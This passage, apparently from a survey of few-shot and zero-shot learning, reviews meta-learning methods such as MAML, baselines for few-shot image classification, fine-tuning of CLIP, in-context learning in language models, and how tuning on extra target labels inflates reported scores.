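θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σᵢ L_i(θ′ᵢ)

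The numbers α and β set the sizes of the steps. On a new task, only the inner update runs.

An invented example shows how MAML differs from ordinary pre-training. A model has one weight θ, and its two tasks have losses θ² and 9(θ − 10)². Pre-training on both tasks minimises the summed loss, which is 90 at θ = 9. MAML with α = 0.05 settles at θ = 1, where the summed loss is 730. But after one gradient step per task, the total is 8.1 starting from θ = 1 and 65.7 starting from θ = 9. The second task has a steep loss, so one step covers nine-tenths of the distance to its optimum from any starting point. A step on the first task covers only one-tenth of the distance, so the best starting point is close to that task's optimum at 0.

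Finn and colleagues demonstrated MAML on sine waves. Each task was a wave with a different amplitude and phase, and the model had to predict the curve from a few points. A network pre-trained on all the waves together was trained on conflicting outputs for the same input, and it adapted badly to a new wave. After MAML training, the same kind of network fitted a new wave from five points. When all the points lay in one half of the range, it could still predict the other half because it had learned that the curves were periodic.

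On 5-way miniImageNet classification, MAML scored 48.7% with one shot and 63.1% with five. Finn and colleagues also tested a baseline that was pre-trained on the seen classes and fine-tuned on the support set, which scored 49.8% with five shots. If that comparison were fair, meta-learning would have improved five-shot accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

### Plain pre-training as a baseline

Chen and colleagues tested this by re-implementing the main methods with the same networks and training settings. Their baseline trains an ordinary classifier on all the seen classes, without episodes. For a new task, it freezes the network that produces the features and trains only a new final layer on the support set. A variant, Baseline++, scores classes by the angle between the features and each class's weights, which encourages images of the same class to have similar features.

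With the same four-layer network, the baseline scored 62.5% on miniImageNet with five shots and MAML scored 62.7%. Much of the old gap arose because earlier researchers had trained the baseline without data augmentation, which adds cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images. Without it, Chen and colleagues' baseline scored 54.5%. With one shot, MAML kept a lead of about four points.

Network size also mattered. On a collection of 200 bird species, the six methods' one-shot scores ranged from 47.1% to 62.3% with a four-layer network and from 67.3% to 73.5% with a 34-layer network, so the worst method on the larger network beat the best on the smaller one. Both results suggest that much of the performance in few-shot classification comes from good features.

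In their most revealing test, Chen and colleagues changed the domain, training on miniImageNet and testing on bird species. The standard protocol draws seen and unseen classes from the same collection. The table gives 5-way, 5-shot accuracy with an 18-layer network.

| Method | miniImageNet to miniImageNet | Birds to birds | miniImageNet to birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.3% | 82.9% | 65.6% |
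| Baseline++ | 75.7% | 83.6% | 62.0% |
| Matching Networks | 68.9% | 84.5% | 53.1% |
| Prototypical Networks | 73.7% | 86.6% | 62.0% |
| MAML | 65.7% | 83.5% | 51.3% |
| RelationNet | 69.8% | 84.1% | 57.7% |

When training and testing both used birds, every meta-learning method beat the plain baseline, but by less than four points. When training used everyday objects and testing still used birds, the baseline beat all of them, and MAML came last, 14 points behind the baseline. Every method lost at least 17 points when the training data changed, far more than the differences between methods trained on birds.

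Episodes do not seem to have taught a general skill of learning from examples, since that skill should have carried over to birds. Chen and colleagues argue that the methods learned to adapt only to classes of one kind because all the practice tasks came from one dataset. The baseline relies less on the similarity between training and test tasks because it fits a new classifier to the support set. Vinyals and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2016, when their method beat ordinary features by almost six points on the random ImageNet classes but fell one point behind them on dogs.

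Two results suggest that meta-learning can still help. Matching Networks and MAML did much better on birds when Chen and colleagues let them adapt further, for example by giving MAML 100 updates, so part of their deficit came from stopping too early. The meta-learning methods also clearly beat the plain baseline at one shot when the domain changed from Omniglot characters to a collection of digits and Latin letters, with RelationNet reaching 75.6% and the baseline 63.9%. With five shots the gap was only about three points. Chen and colleagues think the baseline had overfitted the training characters because they used no data augmentation in that experiment.

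Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) later found, in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, that training and adaptation methods can be chosen completely independently, so a researcher can separately look for the best features and the best way to use a support set. This fits badly with the original argument for episodes, that training should imitate the test.

### What the standard protocol gives away

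Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, measured how much the source collection contributes to a few-shot score. They tested Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks and RelationNet on eight datasets, including photographs, handwriting, music notation and medical scans. The models had either no pre-training, pre-training on other classes of the target dataset, or pre-training on a different dataset.

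Pre-training on other classes of the same dataset added 33.4 points on average over no pre-training, and pre-training on a different dataset added 23.8. So nearly 10 points of a typical standard score came from plentiful labelled data in the target's own domain, which someone short of data would not have. The gap was only two or three points for everyday photographs and much wider for handwriting and music. In 20-way tests on photographs, models pre-trained on other datasets did worse on average than models with no pre-training, an example of what Pan and Yang call negative transfer.

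The labelled examples also helped more when the source data were less suitable. Fine-tuning on the support set added 7.7 points on average after pre-training on a different dataset, compared with 1.4 points after pre-training on the target dataset's other classes. In the second case, fine-tuning with a single shot slightly lowered the score.

The absolute scores in this study are low. Its 5-way one-shot accuracy on Omniglot was 62.3% even with pre-training on other Omniglot characters, compared with about 98% in earlier work. The models trained for only 4,000 episodes on 40 × 40 pixel images, and longer training might change the size of the gaps. The direction of the gaps agrees with Chen and colleagues' result on birds.

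### Adapting large pre-trained vision models

These experiments mostly used small networks trained on at most a few thousand classes. Researchers now usually start from a much larger pre-trained model such as CLIP. The model also gets the class names, so its accuracy is already well above chance before it sees any labelled examples.

Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, show how much the result of few-shot fine-tuning can depend on the update rule. Earlier papers had reported that fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights on a few examples fails, and attributed this to the large number of weights. Most later methods therefore change only a small part of the model or add a small new part to it. Mrabah and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of CLIP's two transformers on 11 datasets with two standard update rules. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes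 the same kind of step as MAML's inner update. Adam, a more common choice, divides each weight's step by an estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. The table gives average accuracy for one of the smaller CLIP models.

| Labelled images per class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 60.2% | 67.7% | 70.6% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 79.1% |
| Adam | 60.2% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 11.4% | 24.8% | 35.0% |

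Fine-tuning with Adam on sixteen examples per class made the model far less accurate than it was with no examples. With a small support set, Adam's estimates of gradient size are too small, and because Adam divides by them, its steps are too large. On three datasets, its first step was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's. When Mrabah and colleagues scaled Adam down so that its first step matched SGD's, its average accuracy over six datasets rose from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above SGD's 74.9%. At least for CLIP, the problem was therefore the step size and not, as previously concluded, the number of weights. Fine-tuning all the weights with SGD also beat the partial fine-tuning methods that Mrabah and colleagues compared it with.

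Results vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show, and labelled examples add little where class names alone already work well. On satellite images of land use, CLIP scored 35.8% from class names alone, 65.1% with one labelled image per class and 92.2% with sixteen. On photographs of food, it scored 78.9% from class names alone and only 81.8% with sixteen labelled images per class.

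Simple methods have kept their advantage in other recent comparisons. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026) examines prototype blending, which mixes CLIP's class-name classifier with class averages from the support images. Even with the best possible mixture, it performs worse than a linear probe, which is a new final layer on frozen features, like Chen and colleagues' baseline. Earlier work reviewed in the paper found that leading add-ons to CLIP beat a linear probe only when tuned on a large set of additional labelled data.

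Results are more mixed for object detection, where the model must also locate each object. *The Second Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection at NTIRE 2026* (2026) reports on a contest that tested detectors on new domains such as marine animals and damage. One team combined three large pre-trained models without fine-tuning them and used the labelled examples only for comparison. The system did worse than a fine-tuned detector on the validation domains but better on the test domains. The team suspects that adapting too many weights to a few examples hurts performance in new domains, which is close to the explanation that Mrabah and colleagues reject for CLIP.

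*A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) favours fine-tuning but finds that its benefits depend on the domain. Few-shot fine-tuning worked well on plants, animals and aerial photographs, and less well on medical images and documents. Some of the domains where it worked less well had zero-shot scores as low as those of some more natural domains, yet needed more labelled examples to reach a given accuracy. A poor zero-shot score therefore does not show how quickly a model will improve with more labelled examples.

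*Few-Shot Adaptation Benchmark for Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models trained on satellite and aerial images across ten datasets. Models with similar zero-shot scores responded very differently to the same few examples, and none of the five adaptation methods was clearly best.

Small differences between such methods may also be noise. For ten-shot object detection, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a spread of 20–28% between runs with different random seeds, even though the benchmark supplies the labelled examples. It recommends treating differences of less than about one point on a single dataset as ties.

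## Examples given in the prompt rather than in training

The few-shot methods described so far all use the labelled examples to compute something, such as a class average, a new final layer or new weights for the whole network, before they answer a query. A large language model can skip that step. The user puts the examples and the new question in the model's input, and the model continues the text. This is called in-context learning, and it became prominent in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

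### How GPT-3 changed the count

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, named their settings by the number of worked examples in the prompt and kept the model's weights fixed in all of them. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction in plain English and no worked examples. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds K examples, usually 10 to 100, which is how many typically fit in the 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-3 could read at a time.

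Suppose the shop with the kettle reviews uses such a model. A zero-shot prompt could be:

```
Decide whether each review is favourable or unfavourable.

Review: Boils fast, but the handle gets too hot to hold.
Verdict:
```

A three-shot prompt for the same review could be:

```
Decide whether each review is favourable or unfavourable.

Review: Still looks new after two years.
Verdict: favourable

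Review: The rim is sharp and I cut my thumb.
Verdict: unfavourable

Review: Quiet, quick and easy to clean.
Verdict: favourable

Review: Boils fast, but the handle gets too hot to hold.
Verdict:
```

The model gives each possible continuation a probability, and the more probable of the two verdicts is its answer. K counts all the examples in the prompt, so this prompt is three-shot even though "unfavourable" has only one example. The instruction is optional in a few-shot prompt, and Brown and colleagues included one only for some tasks.

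Before GPT-3, researchers sometimes used the term "zero-shot transfer" even when the prompt contained examples, because the model's weights were not updated. Brown and colleagues avoided the term because the model still learns from those examples.

The GPT-3 evaluations also used a newly drawn set of K examples for every test question. A 50-shot score on 1,000 questions therefore averages over 1,000 different prompts and, like an average over episodes, doesn't show how much the score depends on which examples were drawn. For many tasks, K was chosen by trying several values on held-out data. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy on six tests.

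| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (give the last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| StoryCloze (choose the ending of a story) | 83.2% | 84.7% | 87.7% |
| HellaSwag (choose the likeliest continuation) | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |

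The gain from examples ranges from under one point to 27 points. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples or recognises one from its pre-training, and thought the answer probably varied by task. The ability to translate must come from pre-training, since no one could learn French from a few dozen sentence pairs. The ability to unscramble words or use an invented word seemed more likely to be learned from the prompt.

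### Recognising a task or learning it

The three kettle reviews could help in two ways. In task recognition, they only show the model that the task is to judge whether a review is positive, which is familiar from the many product reviews it has read. In task learning, the model works out from the examples which kinds of review go with which verdict. If only recognition matters, the examples should work almost as well with the wrong verdicts attached.

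Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested how much it matters whether the examples in a prompt are correctly labelled. They ran six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each model answered with no examples, with 16 correctly labelled examples, and with the same 16 examples given random labels. Correctly labelled examples generally beat no examples by a wide margin. Random labels lowered the score by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

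Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the examples to see why they helped. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from unrelated text usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. When the prompt listed the inputs without labels, or the labels without inputs, the model did about as badly as with no examples. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what the texts look like, which answers are allowed and how the two are laid out. Min and colleagues conclude that, on a strict definition of learning, the models did not learn new tasks at test time. In practice, pairing unlabelled texts with random labels gives nearly the few-shot score without any labelled data.

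The average results don't hold in every case. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Most of the experiments also used models with at most 13 billion weights.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested larger models with up to 32 examples and added a condition in which recognising the task could not help. They removed the instruction and replaced the labels with numbers, so that "positive" might be 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next.

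| Labels in the examples | What can raise the score |
|---|---|
| Correct | recognition and learning |
| Real labels, assigned at random | recognition only |
| Numbers, used consistently within a prompt | learning only |

Averaged over 16 classification datasets, scores with random labels barely changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, recognised the tasks well enough to score about ten points above chance with eight examples. Scores with numbers as labels were poor for small models but rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with the numbers as with the correct words. This explains much of Min and colleagues' result, because smaller models get most of their accuracy from recognising the task.

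Reversed labels are a harder test because the examples contradict the meanings of the words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped "positive" and "negative" in the examples but scored the models against the original answers. They gave 16 examples per class, or 32 in a two-class prompt, compared with 16 in total for Min and colleagues. The accuracy of one large OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the reversed answer 77.5% of the time. Small models barely changed their answers. The largest GPT-3 model fell to about chance but not clearly below it, although it had learned Pan and colleagues' numbered labels. This suggests that learning a new label for a class is easier than reversing familiar ones.

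Training models to follow instructions had mixed effects. Google's Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions, learned meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than PaLM did, by 9.6 points for the smallest version. With reversed labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that reversed labels usually make LLaMA and Falcon models significantly less accurate, so models do use the pairings.

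Studies of these models' internals support the distinction. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified separate heads for recognition and for learning among the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between places in the text. Removing the recognition heads destroyed the model's ability to tell which labels were possible, while removing the learning heads mainly made it choose the wrong one. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

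None of these experiments quite shows a model learning a new task. A model that infers from the prompt that 1 means "positive" has learned a new label for a distinction it could already make. Pan and colleagues similarly point out that mapping examples to concepts from pre-training could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

### What a gain from zero to few shots measures

GPT-3's 27-point gain on WebQuestions cannot come from learning the answers from the examples, because they rarely contain the answer to a new question. The model must have learned most of those answers in training but failed to give them in the expected form. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions or the style of their answers were unlike GPT-3's training text. If so, the zero-shot score of 14.4% understated how many answers the model had learned, and much of the gain reflects how unclear the zero-shot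 prompt was.

The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage, but a model that sees only the text before that word doesn't know that the sentence has to end there, so it may choose a word that continues the sentence. The few-shot prompts used a fill-in-the-blank format with examples showing that exactly one word was missing, and accuracy rose by ten points. The one-shot score was below the zero-shot score, so one example was not enough to establish the pattern. In McDermott and colleagues' terms, the examples reduced Δ_ρ, the loss from a description that does not identify the task.

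Scoring software can also make examples in the prompt appear to help. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, studied GSM8K, a test of school-level arithmetic word problems. Common evaluation software takes the last number in a model's output as its answer, but the zero-shot prompt told models to put the answer in a box, and some wrote other text after it. Prompts with examples beat zero-shot prompts under this scoring, but zero-shot prompts beat them all when Cheng and colleagues scored the number in the box instead.

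Under the old scoring, scores fell as the questions, then the working, then the closing phrase "So the answer is" were blanked out of each example. With everything blanked out, the examples gave no benefit. Much of what looked like better reasoning therefore came from the model putting its answer where the scoring could find it more easily.

The value of a clear description can be put into numbers. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure it by how many examples would reduce the error by the same amount. Their task is a hidden list of *d* numbers, *w*. Each example gives an input *x* and the output *w*·*x* plus random noise. A description is a guess at *w* that is accurate to within about τ for each number. With *c* = 1/τ², the best prediction from the description alone has an error of *d*/*c*. If little else is known about *w*, the error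 after *t* examples is *d*/(*t* − *d* − 1). The two are equal at

*t* = *c* + *d* + 1

With *d* = 5 and τ = 0.1, the description is worth about 106 examples.

That holds if the description is certain to be about the right task. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it belongs to another task, it is worth fewer than five examples, however precise it is, because nothing in the prompt shows whether it applies. After 100 examples, the same description is worth about 84 further examples, because the first 100 have shown whether to trust it. So examples can help by confirming a description as well as by providing information about the task themselves.

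The language models that Nguyen and colleagues tested made far too little use of very precise descriptions when they answered immediately, but most came close to the ideal predictor when they could reason first. A zero-shot score can therefore be low even when the instruction is perfectly clear, and letting the model reason before answering can raise the score without any examples.

### Hundreds or thousands of examples

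If examples only help the model recognise the task, adding more should soon make little difference, and Min and colleagues found little improvement beyond eight. A score that keeps rising over hundreds of examples is better evidence of learning.

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave up to 8,192 examples to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read a million tokens at once. When the model translated from English to Bemba, a Zambian language with little text online, going from one example to 997 raised its score, which measures overlap with a human translation, by 15.3 points. This was enough to beat specialised translation systems. The prompt named the target language from the start, so recognising the task cannot explain the gain. The examples probably supplied vocabulary and grammar that pre-training had not.

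Scores on artificial tasks also rose substantially. In one task, the model reads a string of 20 binary digits and must say whether the running count of ones is odd or even. Its score rose by 36 points between a short prompt and one with 8,192 examples. The score for classifying lists of 64 numbers rose by 21 points. On sentiment analysis with meaningless labels, the score rose by 18 points between 32 and 2,048 examples.

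On competition mathematics problems, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that a model given up to 500 problems without solutions, followed by four solved ones to show the format, did at least as well as when every problem came with a solution. They suggest that the model had already learned to solve such problems from the large amount of mathematics in its pre-training text, and that the extra problems only helped it retrieve that knowledge. With human-written solutions, accuracy on these problems peaked at about 125 examples and then fell.

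At this scale, prompting and training differ mostly in method. The 997 Bemba sentence pairs were the benchmark's whole development set, and a team with that many labelled pairs could have fine-tuned a model on them instead. Agarwal and colleagues found that the two approaches perform comparably. A many-shot score should therefore be compared with the score from fine-tuning on the same examples, because a prompted model can use a lot of target data without any weight updates.

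### Whether examples still help newer models

Instruction-trained models need less help to recognise a task, so a few examples should benefit them less. Cheng and colleagues found this on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. With the scoring corrected, eight examples, chosen at random or by a range of selection methods, mostly gave recent models no advantage over a zero-shot prompt, and on MATH they usually made results worse. Older or very small models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, still gained clearly. For the largest model tested, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights, replacing half the text of the examples with "XXX" made little difference, which suggests that it was making little use of them.

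The results in *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) conflict with this. In its tests of the same 72-billion-weight model, accuracy on MATH rose from 63.2% with no examples to 68.1% with one, 73.5% with three and 79.2% with five. A 32-billion-weight version rose from 42.1% to 54.6%. Its answers averaged 287 tokens with no examples and 289 with five, so the examples did not make it write out more working. Differences in the instruction or in how answers were extracted may explain part of the disagreement, but five examples could also have taught the models something that Cheng and colleagues' selections did not.

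The case against examples is stronger for reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five of them on difficult mathematics and science questions and found that worked solutions in the prompt made them less accurate, although the researchers had chosen examples relevant to each problem. Two of the models had trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the model that wrote the examples, so an unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy.

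*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found examples more useful. On the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, one solved example gave the best or nearly the best accuracy for most sizes of DeepSeek-R1 model. Adding a second or third often lowered accuracy. One example may be enough to show the model what a good answer looks like, and more seem to interfere with its own approach.

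One possible cause of the harm is that examples can limit how long a model reasons. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a pre-trained model without instruction training, reports that the choice of examples strongly affects reasoning scores. Longer worked solutions generally helped, but the developers used zero-shot prompts on the hardest problems to avoid limiting the model's reasoning. Some other models of this kind, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, do much worse without examples, so a zero-shot ranking partly measures which models can work out the expected format unaided.

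Correct examples can also mislead a model about an easy task. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prompted models with 32 labelled film-review sentences, some of which they had rewritten to reverse the meaning. "I can say … that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say … that this film is wonderful", and its label changed from positive to negative. Although every prompt stated the task and every label was correct, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell as the share of rewritten examples grew, in some cases below the zero-shot score. Seeing many such examples may lead the model to expect a reversal where there is none. The drop was largest for smaller models and harder tasks.

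Examples remain useful when they give the model information it lacks or would otherwise get wrong. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested vision-language models with up to 32 examples, some of which contradicted what the models had learned to expect. The researchers balanced the labels wherever possible, so that a model could not improve just by favouring the most common answer.

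### Table models and forecasters

Some systems are called "zero-shot" even though they receive many target examples in their input. One is TabPFN, which takes a table of labelled rows and predicts the answer for a new row. Its developers pre-trained it on large numbers of artificial tables, generated to cover many relationships between columns and answers. When a bank gives it 2,000 past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", its weights don't change, so people who count only the examples used to update weights may call this zero-shot.

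TabPFN is 2,000-shot when it is given 2,000 labelled target examples, even though its weights don't change. Prototypical Networks don't change their weights for new classes either, and researchers have always counted their support images as shots. The whole labelled table has to fit in the computer's memory each time TabPFN makes a prediction, much as GPT-3's examples had to fit into 2,048 tokens.

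Forecasting is harder to classify, because the past values in a series are both the input and a source of examples. Suppose the shop has 60 weeks of kettle sales and asks a pre-trained forecaster for week 61. If eight weeks of sales are enough to predict the next week, the record contains 52 examples: weeks 1 to 8 with the answer in week 9, weeks 2 to 9 with the answer in week 10, and so on. A statistician could fit a small model to those 52 pairs alone. The forecaster is zero-shot only in the sense that nobody trained it on this shop's sales.

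The health-record models that McDermott and colleagues describe have the same feature to a smaller degree, because they forecast from a patient's history. If a patient has left hospital twice before, the record already includes two examples of whether that patient returned within 30 days. The record of a patient in hospital for the first time includes none, but both forecasts are zero-shot.

Whether the past counts as target data depends on the target. If the target is new patients in general, each patient's history is an ordinary input, and the count of zero target examples is right. If the target is one particular series, its past is target data. A fair test then compares the forecaster with a simple method that uses the same past, such as repeating the sales from the same week last year or fitting the 52 pairs. Only the improvement over that method can be credited to pre-training.

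## Help from the target that the shot count leaves out

A forecaster receives past sales, which are target data that the shot count leaves out. Many other zero-shot and few-shot systems also get uncounted help. Researchers may use labelled target data to choose the prompt or training settings, let the model learn from the unlabelled test items, report results from a lucky draw of examples, or shorten the list of possible answers. Such help can raise a score by more than the margin between competing methods.

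### Choosing settings on labelled target data

Researchers who build a few-shot system have to make decisions that the examples do not settle, such as how to word the instruction, how large each training step should be and when to stop. In the formula *f* = *A*(*S*, *Dₙ*, *d*), these decisions fix the procedure *A* and the description *d*. They usually try several options on labelled examples kept apart from the training examples, called a validation set, and keep the option that scores best. If the validation set comes from the target, the prompt of a five-shot system may depend on 500 further target labels. The system also depends on further target labels when researchers search a large labelled pool to pick its five examples.

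*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) separates three setups that researchers had all called few-shot learning. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the system's designers choose settings on other tasks, as in meta-learning. In tuned few-shot learning, the system trains on a few examples, but its designers choose settings on a large validation set from the target. In true few-shot learning, the designers have only the few examples, both for training and for choosing settings. Perez and colleagues put GPT-3 in the tuned category because Brown and colleagues had compared differently worded prompts on validation data. They argue that tuned few-shot learning is not few-shot learning, because anyone who has the validation examples could train on them, and that the fair comparison is with ordinary supervised learning on the few examples and the validation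 set together.

To find out how much the extra labels matter, Perez and colleagues had language models complete facts, such as the name of Dante's birthplace, for 41 kinds of relation. Each relation had about 12 candidate prompts and five examples. They used only those five examples to choose a prompt, in two ways. Leave-one-out cross-validation puts four examples in the prompt, measures the probability the model gives to the fifth answer, and repeats this with each example left out in turn. Minimum description length measures how well the model predicts each example from the ones before it.

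Across nine models with 82 million to 175 billion weights, prompts chosen using five examples scored on average 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, closing only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. The best prompt's lead is probably a little inflated, because Perez and colleagues picked that prompt by its accuracy on the test questions. For most model sizes, choosing a prompt by cross-validation on five examples beat choosing one at random only about 56% of the time, and using 40 examples brought no clear improvement.

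Training settings were just as hard to choose. ADAPET, a leading system at the time, fine-tunes a language model on 32 examples per task. Perez and colleagues tried 16 combinations of two of its settings, the stopping point and the share of words hidden during training. The table gives average scores over eight language tasks.

| Basis for choosing ADAPET's settings | Average score |
|---|---|
| Validation labels (best of 16 combinations) | 77.2% |
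| Random choice (average of 16) | 73.9% |
| Minimum description length on the 32 examples | 73.4% |
| Cross-validation on the 32 examples | 73.0% |
| Worst of 16 | 69.4% |

ADAPET's published score of 77.3% was half a point above that of iPET, an earlier system. Without validation labels for choosing settings, ADAPET scored about four points lower and fell behind iPET. That doesn't prove iPET is better, since Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone designed such elaborate systems without looking at validation scores. But the choice of settings changed ADAPET's score by several times the published gap between the two systems.

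When designers of a zero-shot system make choices by comparing scores on the target task, they use labels that the shot count leaves out. Radford and colleagues admit that they repeatedly checked CLIP's performance on full validation sets while developing it, and that these sets often have thousands of examples, which is unrealistic for true zero-shot use. They also say that their main collection of 27 test datasets is "undeniably co-adapted" with CLIP's development.

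The clearest case is the wording CLIP used around ImageNet's class names. Using "A photo of a dog" instead of "dog", and the same template for every other class, added 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. Perez and colleagues noticed from CLIP's published code that its developers had tuned the prompts and class names on ImageNet's labelled training set. CLIP's 76.2% is still not a supervised score, because no ImageNet label changed the network's weights. Some of the gain of almost five points may not have needed labels either, since someone without any could have guessed that "A photo of a dog" would work better than a bare noun. The labels contributed somewhere between none and all of that gain, plus whatever came from adjusting the class names.

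For zero-shot learning with seen and unseen classes, Xian and colleagues proposed using separate classes for training the system, tuning its settings and testing it. They split a set of 50 animal classes, for example, into 27 for training, 13 for tuning and 10 for testing. Tuning on the test classes breaks the zero-shot assumption. Tuning on images of the training classes favours settings that work well on familiar classes, whereas the test measures performance on new ones.

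Xian and colleagues also repeated the tuning with three different sets of tuning classes. Scores were stable on the large collections of birds and scenes but varied on the animals and on a smaller set of everyday objects, so results can depend partly on which classes are used for tuning, even when the test classes are kept out of it. They also could not reproduce the 76.3% reported on the animals for a method called SSE. They got 64.9% from its published code and features, and only 73.8% when they deliberately tuned it on the test classes.

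### How evaluations in 2025 and 2026 handle tuning

Many evaluations still use target labels that the shot count omits. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* traces this practice in few-shot work on CLIP. Tip-Adapter, an influential method that compares new images with stored examples, originally tuned its two main settings on the test set. The standard test protocol, inherited from the CoOp method, supplies extra validation images.

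*LAMP* (2026) measured what such images contribute. Its few-shot method adds corrections from the inner layers of a model like CLIP to a simpler baseline. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten land-use classes, four shots per class provide 40 labelled images, while the full validation set has 5,400, or 540 per class. With the full validation set, LAMP beat its baseline by 5.3 points on one image network and 6.7 on another. With one validation image per class, the search selected the baseline without corrections in 19 of 20 cases. The gain therefore depended almost entirely on labels outside the four shots.

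Small validation sets avoid this problem but can mislead. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested prompts for deciding whether evidence supports a claim. Two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, then differed by 8.3 points on 120 new ones. At an accuracy of two-thirds, a score on 24 examples has a standard error of almost 10 points, so this is unsurprising.

Other researchers tune only on the examples that count as shots. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* held back part of the ten-shot support set for each search for settings and never used the test data. But the margin on the held-back part did not predict the margin on the test data.

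*The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* used leave-one-out selection on the support set to choose a single number, the mixing weight in prototype blending. Averaged over thousands of combinations of dataset, model and shot count, this came within 0.9 points of the accuracy reached by tuning the weight on the test set. A theoretical formula for the weight, which minimises the error in estimating each class's average, fell 8.5 points short of that accuracy. Selection probably worked better here than for Perez and colleagues because of the amount of data and the kind of choice. Four images of each of 100 classes make 400 labelled examples for setting one number, whereas Perez and colleagues had five examples for choosing among a dozen unrelated prompts.

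Fine-tuning has more settings, and they interact. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, looked for the best settings for each of ten one-shot tasks from EuroSAT. The best number of passes through the data ranged from 15 to 40, and the best step size for the pre-trained network varied by a factor of 25. On a single task, accuracy ranged from about 20% to over 60% depending on the settings. Cross-validation can't help with one example per class, because holding out that example leaves nothing to train on. With a few examples per class, it finds the best settings for fewer shots than the system will use.

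Luo and colleagues therefore avoid choosing a single combination of settings. Their benchmark, FewTrans, trains a classifier with each combination in a grid and averages the classifiers' outputs. In one test on EuroSAT with nine combinations, individual accuracies ranged from 42.5% to 71.0% and averaged 60.0%, while the combined classifier reached 70.2%. A method that works only with exactly the right settings still loses accuracy, as it would in practice. Luo and colleagues centre the grid on the best settings for a separate dataset, which needs no further target labels. Perez and colleagues would call this multi-distribution few-shot learning.

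*Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) replaces the missing validation set with retrieved images. *Few-Shot, Now for Real* (2025) tests existing methods in medical imaging without a validation set, and without the usual assumption that every class has the same number of examples. Under those conditions the methods lost accuracy and occasionally did worse than the same model given no examples.

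Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Optimization before Evaluation*, arguing that a single fixed prompt is unfair to some models and that evaluators should tune the prompt for each model before comparing them. They tested five language models on eight datasets, using software that rewrites the instruction. The rankings before and after tuning had an average Kendall's tau of only 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the GSM8K arithmetic test, an open model with 8 billion weights moved to first place. Some of the changes in rank may be noise, because they ran each optimisation only once and small differences can reorder five models. The gains in score can still be large. In *FLARE* (2026), prompt optimisation raised GPT-5.1's score on an emotion-classification task from 37.5% to 52.7%, although that is the best result among several sizes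 of validation set.

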